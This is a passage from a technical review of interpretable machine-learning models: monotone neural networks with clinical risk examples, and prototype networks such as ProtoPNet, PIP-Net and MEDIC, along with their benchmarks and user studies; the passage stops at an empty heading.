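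The proof adds such steps together. Suppose three patients should have log-odds of −3, −2 and 0. The first three layers produce one unit that is on for the second and third patients and another that is on only for the third. The last layer starts at −3, adds 1 when the first unit is on, and adds 2 when the other is on. Because the patients are in order of risk, no step is negative, so the last layer needs no negative weights. The same construction works for any number of patients, as long as their risks are consistent with the required directions.

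Sartor and colleagues also noticed that −max(0, −z) equals min(0, z), so a negative weight before a ReLU unit and another after it produce a unit that is flat on the right. In their design, a positive weight w multiplies max(0, z) and a negative one multiplies max(0, −z). Neither product decreases as z increases, so the weights can take any sign during training, and the designer doesn't have to choose the mix of units beforehand.

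### Other ways to guarantee a direction

A lattice stores the model's output at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone in a predictor if moving to the next corner along that predictor never lowers the stored value, a condition that a training program can enforce with simple inequalities. With two grid points per predictor, D predictors need 2^D corners, which is 1,024 for 10 predictors and about 70 trillion for the 46 predictors in the pneumonia data. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) criticizes lattices for this growth and for the rigid shapes that interpolation produces. Deep lattice networks combine lattices with simple one-predictor curves.

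Another approach is to make the slope positive and then integrate it. In *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Wehenkel and Louppe, 2019), a network g has an output that is always positive, and the prediction is

f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt

Since g is the slope of f and is always positive, f always rises. The weights inside g can have any sign, so the slope can increase or decrease, and f is nearly level wherever g is close to zero. The disadvantage is that each prediction requires approximating an integral.

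*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) limits how steep a network can be and then adds a linear term. If the network's slope in a predictor always lies between −λ and λ, adding λx gives a slope between 0 and 2λ. The limit also stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the prediction. But λ has to be large enough, because the model can't fit a true risk that rises faster than 2λ.

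Softer methods leave the network unrestricted and penalise slopes with the wrong sign during training. These penalties usually apply only at the training cases, so the prediction may still move in the wrong direction for an unusual patient. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) searches an ordinary ReLU network for pairs of cases that violate monotonicity and uses them to correct the training. It also enforces monotonicity when the network makes predictions, which guarantees that they follow the rule, but the searches take a lot of computation.

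### Benchmarks, depth and size

Sartor and colleagues compared their design with eight other monotone methods on five datasets. These are some of the results (the car data measure fuel consumption, and a lower error is better):

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Cars, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid units | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 |
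| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.34 |
| Three kinds of unit | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 8.37 |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 |
| Weights that choose the unit | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |

On the COMPAS and loan data, the old design with sigmoid units is within 0.2 percentage points of the newest one. The newer designs have a clear advantage only on the car data. The heart disease data have 13 predictors, two of them monotone. The dataset is small, so the lead of four percentage points may be due to a few patients. The comparison does not include an unrestricted network, so it cannot show how much the monotone constraint reduces accuracy.

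Mikulincer and Reichman studied how large monotone networks have to be, using units that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. An ordinary network needs only two layers to approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. A monotone network with two or more predictors needs more than two layers to approximate every continuous monotone function. An example adapted from theirs illustrates why. Suppose two abnormal test results are dangerous only in combination, so that their contribution to risk should be 1 when both are at level 1, but 0 when neither is raised or only one is, even to level 2.

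If a unit is on when both results are at level 1, its weights w₁ and w₂ add up to at least its threshold. Twice the larger weight is at least as large as that sum, so the unit is also on when only the result with the larger weight is at level 2. Each unit that adds to the predicted risk when both results are at level 1 therefore also adds to it when one of them alone is at level 2. The last layer has no negative weights to cancel this, so the network can't give 1 when both results are at level 1 and 0 in both cases where only one result is at level 2.

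A monotone network with four layers can fit any data that respect the required directions. One construction uses (d + 2)n units for n patients and d predictors, or 12,000 units for 1,000 patients and 10 predictors. Some monotone functions provably need exponentially many units in a monotone network but only polynomially many in an ordinary one. The function used in the proof comes from graph theory, and there is no reason to expect risk curves to resemble it. For a clinical model with a few dozen predictors, choosing the right units and enough layers probably matters more than this difference in size.

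### What a fixed direction tells a doctor

Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. It guarantees only that taking the drug never lowers the predicted risk. This holds for a network that has learned exactly how the drug harms only patients with poor kidney function, but it would also hold if the drug added 2 for everyone or nothing for anyone.

In a monotone network, the size of an effect can depend on all the other predictors, as in a black box. A doctor can run the network with and without the drug to see how much it added for one patient, but the answer may be different for the next patient. If the network is also additive, each predictor has one curve that shows the size and shape of its effect as well as its direction. An analyst can build such a model by making some of the small networks in a neural additive model monotone.

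Because the effect's direction is fixed, if a laboratory result is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, the model's predictions at 1 and 5 are the lowest and highest it could give for that patient. Reviewers also don't have to search the model for places where a worse result on a constrained predictor lowers the risk, because there aren't any.

### MonoNet: monotone from an inner layer onward

MonoNet applies the constraint to only part of the network. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) introduced it in *MonoNet*, and Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) developed it further in a longer paper of the same name. They observe that people find linear models readable because they can tell whether the output rises or falls with a predictor, regardless of the other predictors. A monotone model keeps this property without having to be linear.

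The first layers of a MonoNet are unrestricted and end in a small "interpretable layer". All weights from there to the output are positive. The network multiplies each interpretable unit by a learned number α and each output by a learned number β, so a unit raises an output if αβ is positive and lowers it if αβ is negative. The unrestricted layers can combine the predictors in any way, which gives the network much more freedom than one that is monotone in the predictors themselves.

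(The directions are less free than the 2023 paper suggests when there are several outputs. If one unit raises output A and lowers output B, the two βs have opposite signs, so no unit can raise both. This doesn't affect a risk model with one output.)

Nguyen and colleagues tested MonoNet on 81,075 single cells from 20 immune cell populations, using measurements of 13 surface markers. The network's interpretable layer had eight units. MonoNet classified 90.2% of the test cells correctly, compared with 88.9% for a decision tree five levels deep and 99.6% for an unrestricted tree 17 levels deep.

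The team had to use post-hoc methods to interpret the eight units. For each unit, they compared the markers of the 20% of cells that activated it most with those of the 20% that activated it least. They also calculated SHAP values and used an algorithm to search for causal links. For the fourth unit, the first two methods selected the same four markers, but all three agreed on only two, CD3 and CD19. The part of the network between the predictors and the interpretable layer therefore has the same problem as any other black box, although there is less of it to explain.

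Nguyen and colleagues write that their model is "not fully interpretable with respect to the input features" and that monotonicity may be too strong a constraint for some tasks. On simple tabular data, they found the model about as accurate as established interpretable models and concluded that it may not be worth the extra effort. On a mammography dataset, for example, its accuracy was 71.7% (standard deviation 7.7 points over ten runs), compared with 76.3% for a decision tree.

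They also point out that the last layer of any ordinary network is already monotone, so every network meets the definition if the interpretable layer is the last hidden layer. The constraint helps a reader only if the units in the chosen layer mean something, and nothing in the design ensures that they do. For structured clinical data, where predictors such as age already have a meaning, it makes more sense to constrain the predictors directly.

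### Cardiovascular risk that can only grow with time

In one recent test on patients, *Deep Neural Network With a Smooth Monotonic Output Layer* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the monotone constraint applies to time instead of the predictors. The network predicts when a person will first have a heart attack or stroke, or die from coronary heart disease. The chance of such an event within 15 years can't be lower than the chance within 10 years, so the predicted risk must never fall as the period gets longer.

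Their model starts from an existing network, Dynamic-DeepHit, which reads the measurements from all of a person's past visits. Its original output layer divides the future into intervals, gives each one a probability, and assumes that everyone has the event before a fixed end date. Zhou and colleagues replaced this layer with the smooth monotonic output layer (SMOL), which works as follows:

1. The network produces a list of numbers for the person, and the layer makes all but the first of them positive.
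2. It adds them up one after another, which gives an increasing list.
3. It uses the increasing list as weights for a row of overlapping smooth bumps, called B-splines, spread along the time axis. Their weighted sum is a smooth curve O that always rises.
4. The chance that a person who is free of events at time t is still free of them at a later time s is e^(O(t) − O(s)).

For example, if O is 0.50 at year 10 and 0.65 at year 20, the chance of staying free of events over those ten years is e^(−0.15), or 86%, so the risk is 14%. If O reaches 0.80 at year 25, the risk from year 10 to year 25 is 26%.

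The data came from five long-running American community studies and covered 31,417 people, of whom 7,468 had an event. The seven predictors were age at enrolment, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, smoking, and treatment for high blood pressure or diabetes. Following an American guideline, the team trained separate models for white women, white men, Black women and Black men.

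They compared the models using the C-index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had the event earlier also had the higher predicted risk. These are the averages over 20 random divisions of the data, for predictions made at year 10 about events up to year 20:

| Model | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
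|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, first visit only | 75.2% | 70.6% | 74.9% | 67.1% |
| Joint statistical model of visits and events | 78.8% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | 80.4% | 75.7% | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| Dynamic-DeepHit with SMOL | 82.0% | 78.7% | 83.5% | 77.0% |

The new layer improved on the original network in all 16 combinations of group and period, by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Its advantage over the older methods was smaller when it had less history to use. For white men at year 5, with events counted up to year 10, it scored 73.4%, while Cox regression scored 75.4% using only the first visit and the joint model scored 76.4%.

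These results provide little evidence about the value of monotonicity. The original output layer already produced a risk that never falls, because it added up the probabilities of successive intervals. The improvement must come from something else, perhaps the smooth curve or dropping the assumption that everyone eventually has an event. Zhou and colleagues report the C-index but not calibration. The test patients came from the same five studies as the training patients, so this was not an external validation.

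The constraint also doesn't make the network readable. The part that turns blood pressure and cholesterol into a list of numbers is still a black box, and the network could predict a lower risk for a smoker than for an otherwise identical non-smoker. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) also uses a monotone network to produce a risk that accumulates over time.

### Fixing the direction of clinical predictors

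Published tests of networks that are monotone in clinical predictors appear rare, apart from those on small benchmarks such as the heart disease data. Commercial interest seems greater outside medicine. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) mentions lattice methods in ranking systems already in use and a credit bureau's patent on a monotone network for credit risk. The most relevant medical studies impose monotonicity on boosted trees.

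Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer, 74.9% of whom were alive ten years later. They trained an ordinary neural network and boosted trees on the same data to predict survival from 23 predictors. Both models predicted better survival for some later cancer stages than for earlier ones, but the stages affected differed between the models. Even with more than 68,000 training patients, some of the boosted trees' curves ran in the wrong direction, including in ranges with plenty of data.

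The team surveyed five clinicians about which predictors should always raise or always lower survival. After further discussion with a clinical collaborator, they settled on nine that should lower it, including age, other illnesses, PSA level and several measures of stage and tumour grade. They then retrained the boosted trees with these directions fixed. The AUROC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. In repeated tests with smaller training sets, the constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients and equally accurate with 300 to 8,000.

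This is good evidence that enforcing the correct directions reduces the accuracy of boosted trees little or not at all on this task. The same is probably true of networks, because the ordinary network made the same kind of mistake, but Vallon and colleagues did not train a constrained one. Some of the guarantees are also less useful than they seem. The overall stage group depends largely on the separate scores for the tumour, lymph nodes and distant spread, which are also predictors, so raising the stage group while keeping those scores fixed rarely describes a real patient.

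*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting the return of bladder cancer. Seven constraints removed every violation the researchers had found, without reducing the AUROC. The constrained trees scored 0.723, compared with 0.713 for logistic regression and 0.628 for EORTC, an established risk score. The difference from logistic regression was not statistically significant.

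One test patient had a high-grade tumour at an early stage. In the unconstrained trees, the high grade lowered the patient's predicted risk by 0.6 percentage points and the early stage raised it by 0.5. With the constraints, the grade raised the risk by 0.2 points and the stage lowered it by 0.3. The prediction rose only from 27.0% to 28.7%, so a doctor who looked at the reasons for it would notice a change that a test of accuracy would hardly detect.

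According to Vallon and colleagues, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) found in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* that experts preferred rules consistent with medical knowledge, and that the constraints used to produce those rules did not make them less accurate. This is some evidence for fixing directions when doctors have to accept a model before using it. But the study was about rules, which people can read in full, and a preference for such rules doesn't show that doctors make better decisions with them.

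Vallon and colleagues ran a related experiment with six clinicians and 216 patients. For each patient, one clinician saw SHAP plots from a constrained and an unconstrained model, without knowing how the models differed, and chose the better prediction. The more the two explanations differed, the more likely the clinician was to choose the constrained model (p = 0.031). Because only one clinician reviewed each patient, the experiment didn't measure agreement between clinicians. Each model was also trained on only 400 patients, and models trained on more data would probably differ less.

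### When the required direction is wrong

A constraint helps only if it is true. Vallon and colleagues found that directions contrary to clinical experience reduced accuracy. Blood pressure has no single right direction, because its effect can be U-shaped. Suppose that systolic pressures of 80, 140 and 190 should contribute +1.0, −0.3 and +0.6 to the log-odds of death, and that patients at 140 are ten times as common as those at 80. If the curve may never fall, the closest fit (by least squares on the log-odds) gives the first two groups the same value, their weighted average:

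(1 × 1.0 + 10 × (−0.3)) / 11 = −0.18

Predictions for patients at 140 lose little accuracy, but the model understates the log-odds of death for patients at 80 by 1.18, so their true odds are more than three times the predicted odds. Because there are few patients at 80, the AUROC might hardly change.

The simplest solution is to leave blood pressure unconstrained. An analyst who wants some protection against odd dips can instead split it into two predictors, the amounts below and above 120, and require the risk to rise with each. The curve is then U-shaped, but the analyst has to choose the turning point beforehand, and a wrong choice would again force the curve to rise where it should fall.

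Fixing a direction also can't recover an effect that is masked in the data. In the pneumonia records, a constraint would stop the model from lowering the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but fitting the data would still reduce the effect to zero, which is much the same as deleting the asthma term.

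## ProtoPNet: classifying by similarity to learned examples

An additive network shows a curve for each predictor, which helps a reader only if the predictor means something by itself, as age does but a single pixel of a photograph does not. Prototype networks, developed mainly for images, show the reader a set of learned reference examples and a score for how closely a new case resembles each one. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Cynthia Rudin helped develop both ProtoPNet and an earlier network that compared whole images.

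### Whole images as prototypes

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the earlier network, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (a vector) and a decoder that turns a vector back into an image. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the network learns 15 prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. To classify an image, the network computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each prototype, then uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of these distances for each of the ten digits. A prototype that looks like a 6 when decoded has a large negative weight for "6", so a long distance from it lowers the total for that digit.

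The training loss has four terms. The first penalises wrong classifications, and the second penalises poor reconstructions by the decoder. The third keeps every prototype close to at least one training image, and the fourth keeps every training image close to at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues dropped the third term in a test on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. When they dropped the fourth, some prototypes were nearly identical and the set did not cover all the data.

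The interpretable network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network. On the car pictures, where the task was to identify the viewing angle, the interpretable network scored 93.5% and the ordinary one 94.2%, a difference of one picture out of 154. The decoded cars all had the same average colour, which showed that the network did not use colour to judge the angle.

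A whole-image prototype cannot show which part of an image matters. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, reports that the decoder also fails to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs. ProtoPNet removes the decoder and compares parts of images instead of whole images.

### From a photograph to a prediction

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird in five steps:

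1. An encoder turns the photograph, which is 224 pixels high and wide, into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector has between 128 and 512 numbers and roughly describes one patch of the photograph.
2. The network computes the squared distance d² between each of the 49 vectors and each prototype, which is a vector of the same length.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
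4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. The result measures how strongly the prototype's part appears somewhere in the photograph.
5. A linear layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds up a total for each species. A standard formula, softmax, converts the totals into probabilities.

If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 give similarities of 9.2, 4.6, 2.4, 0.7 and 0.1, so only very close matches contribute much.

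Take an invented model with two species of woodpecker and three prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for species A | Weight for species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of species A | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wing of species A | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head of species B | 4.0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The total for species A is 4.6 + 1.2 = 5.8, and the total for species B is 4.4. The probability of species A is 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%. A reader can see that the heads hardly separate the two species and that the wing accounts for most of the difference between the totals. Without the wing, the probability would be 55%.

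### How the network learns its prototypes

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. The photographs are labeled only by species, so the network has to find useful parts such as heads and wings on its own.

In the first stage of training, the weights of the linear layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The encoder and the prototypes change to reduce

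classification error + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all photographs. Training reduces it so that each photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign, so reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes. A prototype that matched a feature common to many species, such as a plain brown wing, would increase both the separation cost and the classification error.

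After the first stage, a prototype is only a point in the encoder's space and may not correspond to any picture. The second stage replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same species, so the network can display a real patch for every prototype. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the totals of the two leading species are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a gap of at least 14. The two matches in their example of a red-bellied woodpecker add up to only 10.9 (6.5 for the head and 4.4 for the wing), so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

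The last stage retrains the linear layer while the encoder and prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the weights connecting each prototype to species other than its own from −0.5 towards zero. This makes the explanations easier to follow, because the network relies less on reasoning like "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with unrestricted networks that used the same encoders and the same cropped photographs:

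| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototype layer lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points with four of the encoders and raised it with the other two. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black-box model on cropped images. This second comparison favors ProtoPNet, because combining three networks without the prototype layer would probably have raised their accuracy too. The combined model also has 30 prototypes per species for the reader to examine. All these encoders are now old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

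### Matches that a person would not see

Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet's reasoning to the way ornithologists and physicians explain difficult cases, and they support the comparison with examples. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) noted in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* that ProtoPNet's interpretability had not been evaluated quantitatively.

The explanations make sense only if patches with similar vectors also look similar to a person, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*

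For the first test, they took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and picked a prototype that matched sensibly, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. A program then altered the pixels in 40 small steps to lower the similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere, such as at the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. In the published examples, the network still predicted the correct species but matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a very high similarity score.

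The team then tried this on 200 photographs, attacking the five strongest matches in each. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks on images with similar noise reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

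In a second test, which needed no attack, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as low-quality JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and original photographs. The networks were right 80% to 82% of the time when the test photographs had the same compression as the training data, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the original test photographs. The similarity scores of the strongest prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often scored highest instead.

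The networks had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue, since it narrows the choice from 200 species to 100. They were more accurate on the compressed test set than the same designs trained on ordinary photographs (76% to 80%). But a user would have seen only a bird's head next to a similar head, with nothing to suggest that compression mattered. Compressing random training photographs of every species closed most of the accuracy gap and made the scores more stable, but did not completely solve the problem.

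The attack is limited evidence against prototypes, because carefully designed noise can fool most neural networks. The compression test is more relevant to medicine, where images from different hospitals may come from different machines. In Rudin's own example, a chest X-ray network picked up on the same kind of clue, the word "portable". Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

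### Why close vectors can look different

The loss trains the encoder to place patches so that distances separate the species, but it does not measure whether two neighbouring patches would look alike to a person.

Suppose an encoder described each patch with only two numbers, one for redness and one for fine grain. A woodpecker's red head and a red berry might both be at (0.9, 0.1). The distance between them is zero, so the berry gets the maximum similarity of 9.2. After heavy image compression, the same head might move to (0.9, 0.6). Its squared distance from the original is then 0.25, which gives a similarity of 1.6. A person would say that the two heads look alike and the berry looks different. Real encoders use at least 128 numbers, none with a name that would help a reader find such a mistake.

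The displayed patch can also be misleading. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest 5% of values. This assumes that the encoder preserves positions in the image, as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. In a deep encoder, the vector at one position also depends on pixels well outside the corresponding patch, so the rectangle may leave out pixels that contributed to the match.

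### Whether people can judge the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. Two came from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each branch. The other two were heat maps from the post-hoc method Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and they did not see the names of the predicted species, so they had to rely on the explanations.

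In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one. The last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly:

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
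| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They believed the smallest share with ProtoPNet, but its explanations were less useful than post-hoc heat maps for picking the right species. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations. With ProtoTree, for instance, they showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two, because pilot participants found the full tree overwhelming.

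Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies, where a negative number apparently means agreement. Because neither was statistically significant, they conclude that there is a gap between the ratings and the scores. This is weak evidence, because the p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what one would get from comparing only ten ranks, and such a small comparison could easily miss moderate agreement.

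Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses. This preference is worrying because the explanations often led them to believe wrong predictions. However, these were laypeople looking at birds. A radiologist who knows what a tumour looks like might reject a bad match that a layperson would accept.

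The position paper *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) defends prototypes by arguing that people naturally judge a case by its resemblance to a typical example, so explanations based on similarity suit them better than lists of numerical weights. This is a good reason to expect people to find prototypes easy to use. But ease of use does not make people better at noticing a false match, and an explanation that feels natural may make a wrong prediction more convincing.

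More recent user studies had similar results. *EPIC* (2025) describes a method that adds prototype explanations to an existing image network. Participants shown these explanations recognised correct predictions but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. In a second study, participants saw explanations for the two leading classes and correctly guessed the model's choice more often than chance.

### Repairs

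Some repairs are meant to explain what a match is based on. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype of a trained ProtoPNet, which amounts to a post-hoc explanation of a model that was supposed not to need one. Another approach shows several patches for each prototype so that readers can look for what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates colour from other features, but according to *OPAL* (2026), it depends on a second network to find the parts of the object.

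Other fixes change how the network learns. ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, so it needs far fewer of them. PIP-Net makes two altered versions of the same image patch, for example with different colours, and trains the network to assign both to the same prototype. This discourages prototypes that depend on superficial details. PIP-Net's linear layer has no negative weights, and the network can leave an image unclassified if no prototype matches it well.

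People can also correct prototypes by hand. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users pick a prototype that seems to combine two things and sort its patches into two groups. The network then splits the prototype, and users judge whether the resulting prototypes are more consistent. This works only if users can see the inconsistency in the patches, which they could not in the compression experiment.

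In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on networks of this kind and concluded that the gap between computed and human similarity was still unresolved.

### The 2025 comparison

Schlinge and colleagues retrained three of these designs with the same encoder and measured them on four image collections. These are the results for birds, where "active" means that a prototype's score was more than a tenth of the highest score in the photograph:

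| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

Because 99.3% of ProtoPNet's weights were zero, the sum for each species used only about 14 prototypes. The full set of 1,348 matches for one photograph would be too many for a reader to check. A reader could check the sums for the leading species and its closest rival, but hardly those for all 200. About a fifth of the remaining weights were negative, so the network still relied partly on what a bird did not look like.

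According to the original ProtoPNet paper, which introduced the pruning step, pruning can automatically remove prototypes that match the background instead of the bird. Here it removed about 108 prototypes. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, so some of the removed prototypes had evidently helped the network to classify birds. The remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before.

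PIP-Net was the most accurate design on all four collections. Its matches also changed least when the team slightly altered the brightness, colour and sharpness of the photographs and added noise and mild JPEG compression. This is good evidence that its training method reduces the instability that Hoffmann and colleagues found. But all three designs did poorly when the team checked whether a prototype always matched the same part of a bird. A prototype that seemed to represent a wing in one photograph often matched other parts in other photographs.

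Accuracy was lower than in the original papers, by 5% to 10% for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on the bird and car collections and by 8% for PIP-Net. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to their settings, which included a coarser grid for PIP-Net. The comparison is therefore more useful for ranking the designs under equal conditions than for estimating how accurate each can be.

### Better prototypes from newer encoders

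Later designs use stronger encoders and check their prototypes more directly. *Tell me why* (2025) builds prototypes on top of large pretrained vision models. It tested how consistent they are in a small user study with 50 random images per prototype. All 50 images for one prototype showed a bird's breast, and 82% of those for another showed people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that look on average 17% more like the input image than those of the best competing design. It measured this similarity with two automatic metrics meant to follow human judgement, because collecting enough human ratings was not feasible.

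*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. Its network has 1,024 prototypes, assigns every patch to exactly one of them, and uses at most 16 per photograph. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, it reached 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for the unrestricted encoder it is built on. But a small transformer combines the patches before the final classification, so the prediction is no longer a simple sum of similarity scores. The user can see which parts the network found but cannot calculate how much each contributed.

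### An exact sum of opaque scores

ProtoPNet scores each species with a weighted sum of similarity scores. Anyone who has the scores and weights can recalculate the total and see what each prototype added, as with the terms of an additive model. The two designs differ in what goes into the sum. A doctor can check the age that enters an additive model against the patient's record. A similarity of 4.6 comes from a deep encoder and means only that two vectors are close, so the reader has to guess whether colour, shape, texture or file compression made them so.

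MonoNet has the same weakness, since its readable layer also sits on top of an unrestricted network. The weakness would remain if the prototypes were patients instead of birds. A doctor could read every laboratory value and diagnosis in such a prototype, but an encoder between the record and the comparison could still make two patients appear similar for reasons the doctor cannot see.

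## Prototype networks for patient records

ProtoPNet can compare photographs patch by patch because neighbouring pixels are related. The order of columns in a patient's record is arbitrary, so albumin can be listed next to age or cholesterol without any loss of information. A network that compares parts of patient records therefore first needs a way to determine which fields make up a part.

*An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) presents MEDIC, which adapts ProtoPNet to medical tables and learns its prototype parts. Each part is a short list of conditions, such as a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver, and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

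### From test results to parts

MEDIC divides each numerical predictor into three ranges. Gradient descent can't learn sharp limits directly, because moving a limit slightly usually changes no prediction, so training starts with soft ranges. Each range k has a centre μₖ, and a value x belongs to it to the degree

bₖ = exp(−(x − μₖ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(x − μⱼ)²/2σ²)

where σ sets how much the ranges overlap. Training moves the centres. MEDIC then switches to hard ranges, assigning each value to the nearest centre, so the limits lie halfway between neighbouring centres.

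Suppose the centres for bilirubin are 0.50, 1.08 and 5.78, and σ is 1. A patient with a level of 0.8 belongs 49.9% to the lowest range and 50.1% to the middle one. After the switch to hard limits, which are 0.79 and 3.43, this patient is entirely in the middle range. A patient at 3.4 is also in the middle range, but one at 0.78 is in the lowest.

Each patient is now a list b of zeros and ones, with one entry for every range or category. To form a part, MEDIC multiplies this list entry by entry with a mask, a learned list of weights that are mostly zero. Only the entries that the mask selects remain. The training loss is

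classification error + λ₁ · (average size of the mask weights) − λ₂ · (average distance between prototypes)

The λ₁ term keeps the parts short, and the λ₂ term spreads the prototypes out. When the ranges become hard, MEDIC also rounds the mask weights to 0 or 1.

The remaining steps follow ProtoPNet. A small encoder turns each part into a vector of 2 to 16 numbers. For each prototype zⱼ, the network finds the patient's closest part:

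Dⱼ = minᵢ ‖encoder(mask i × b) − zⱼ‖²

A linear layer converts these distances into class probabilities. In the last stage of training, MEDIC replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a training patient's record and retrains only the linear layer. Each displayed prototype is therefore a set of conditions that a real patient met.

### Following one patient

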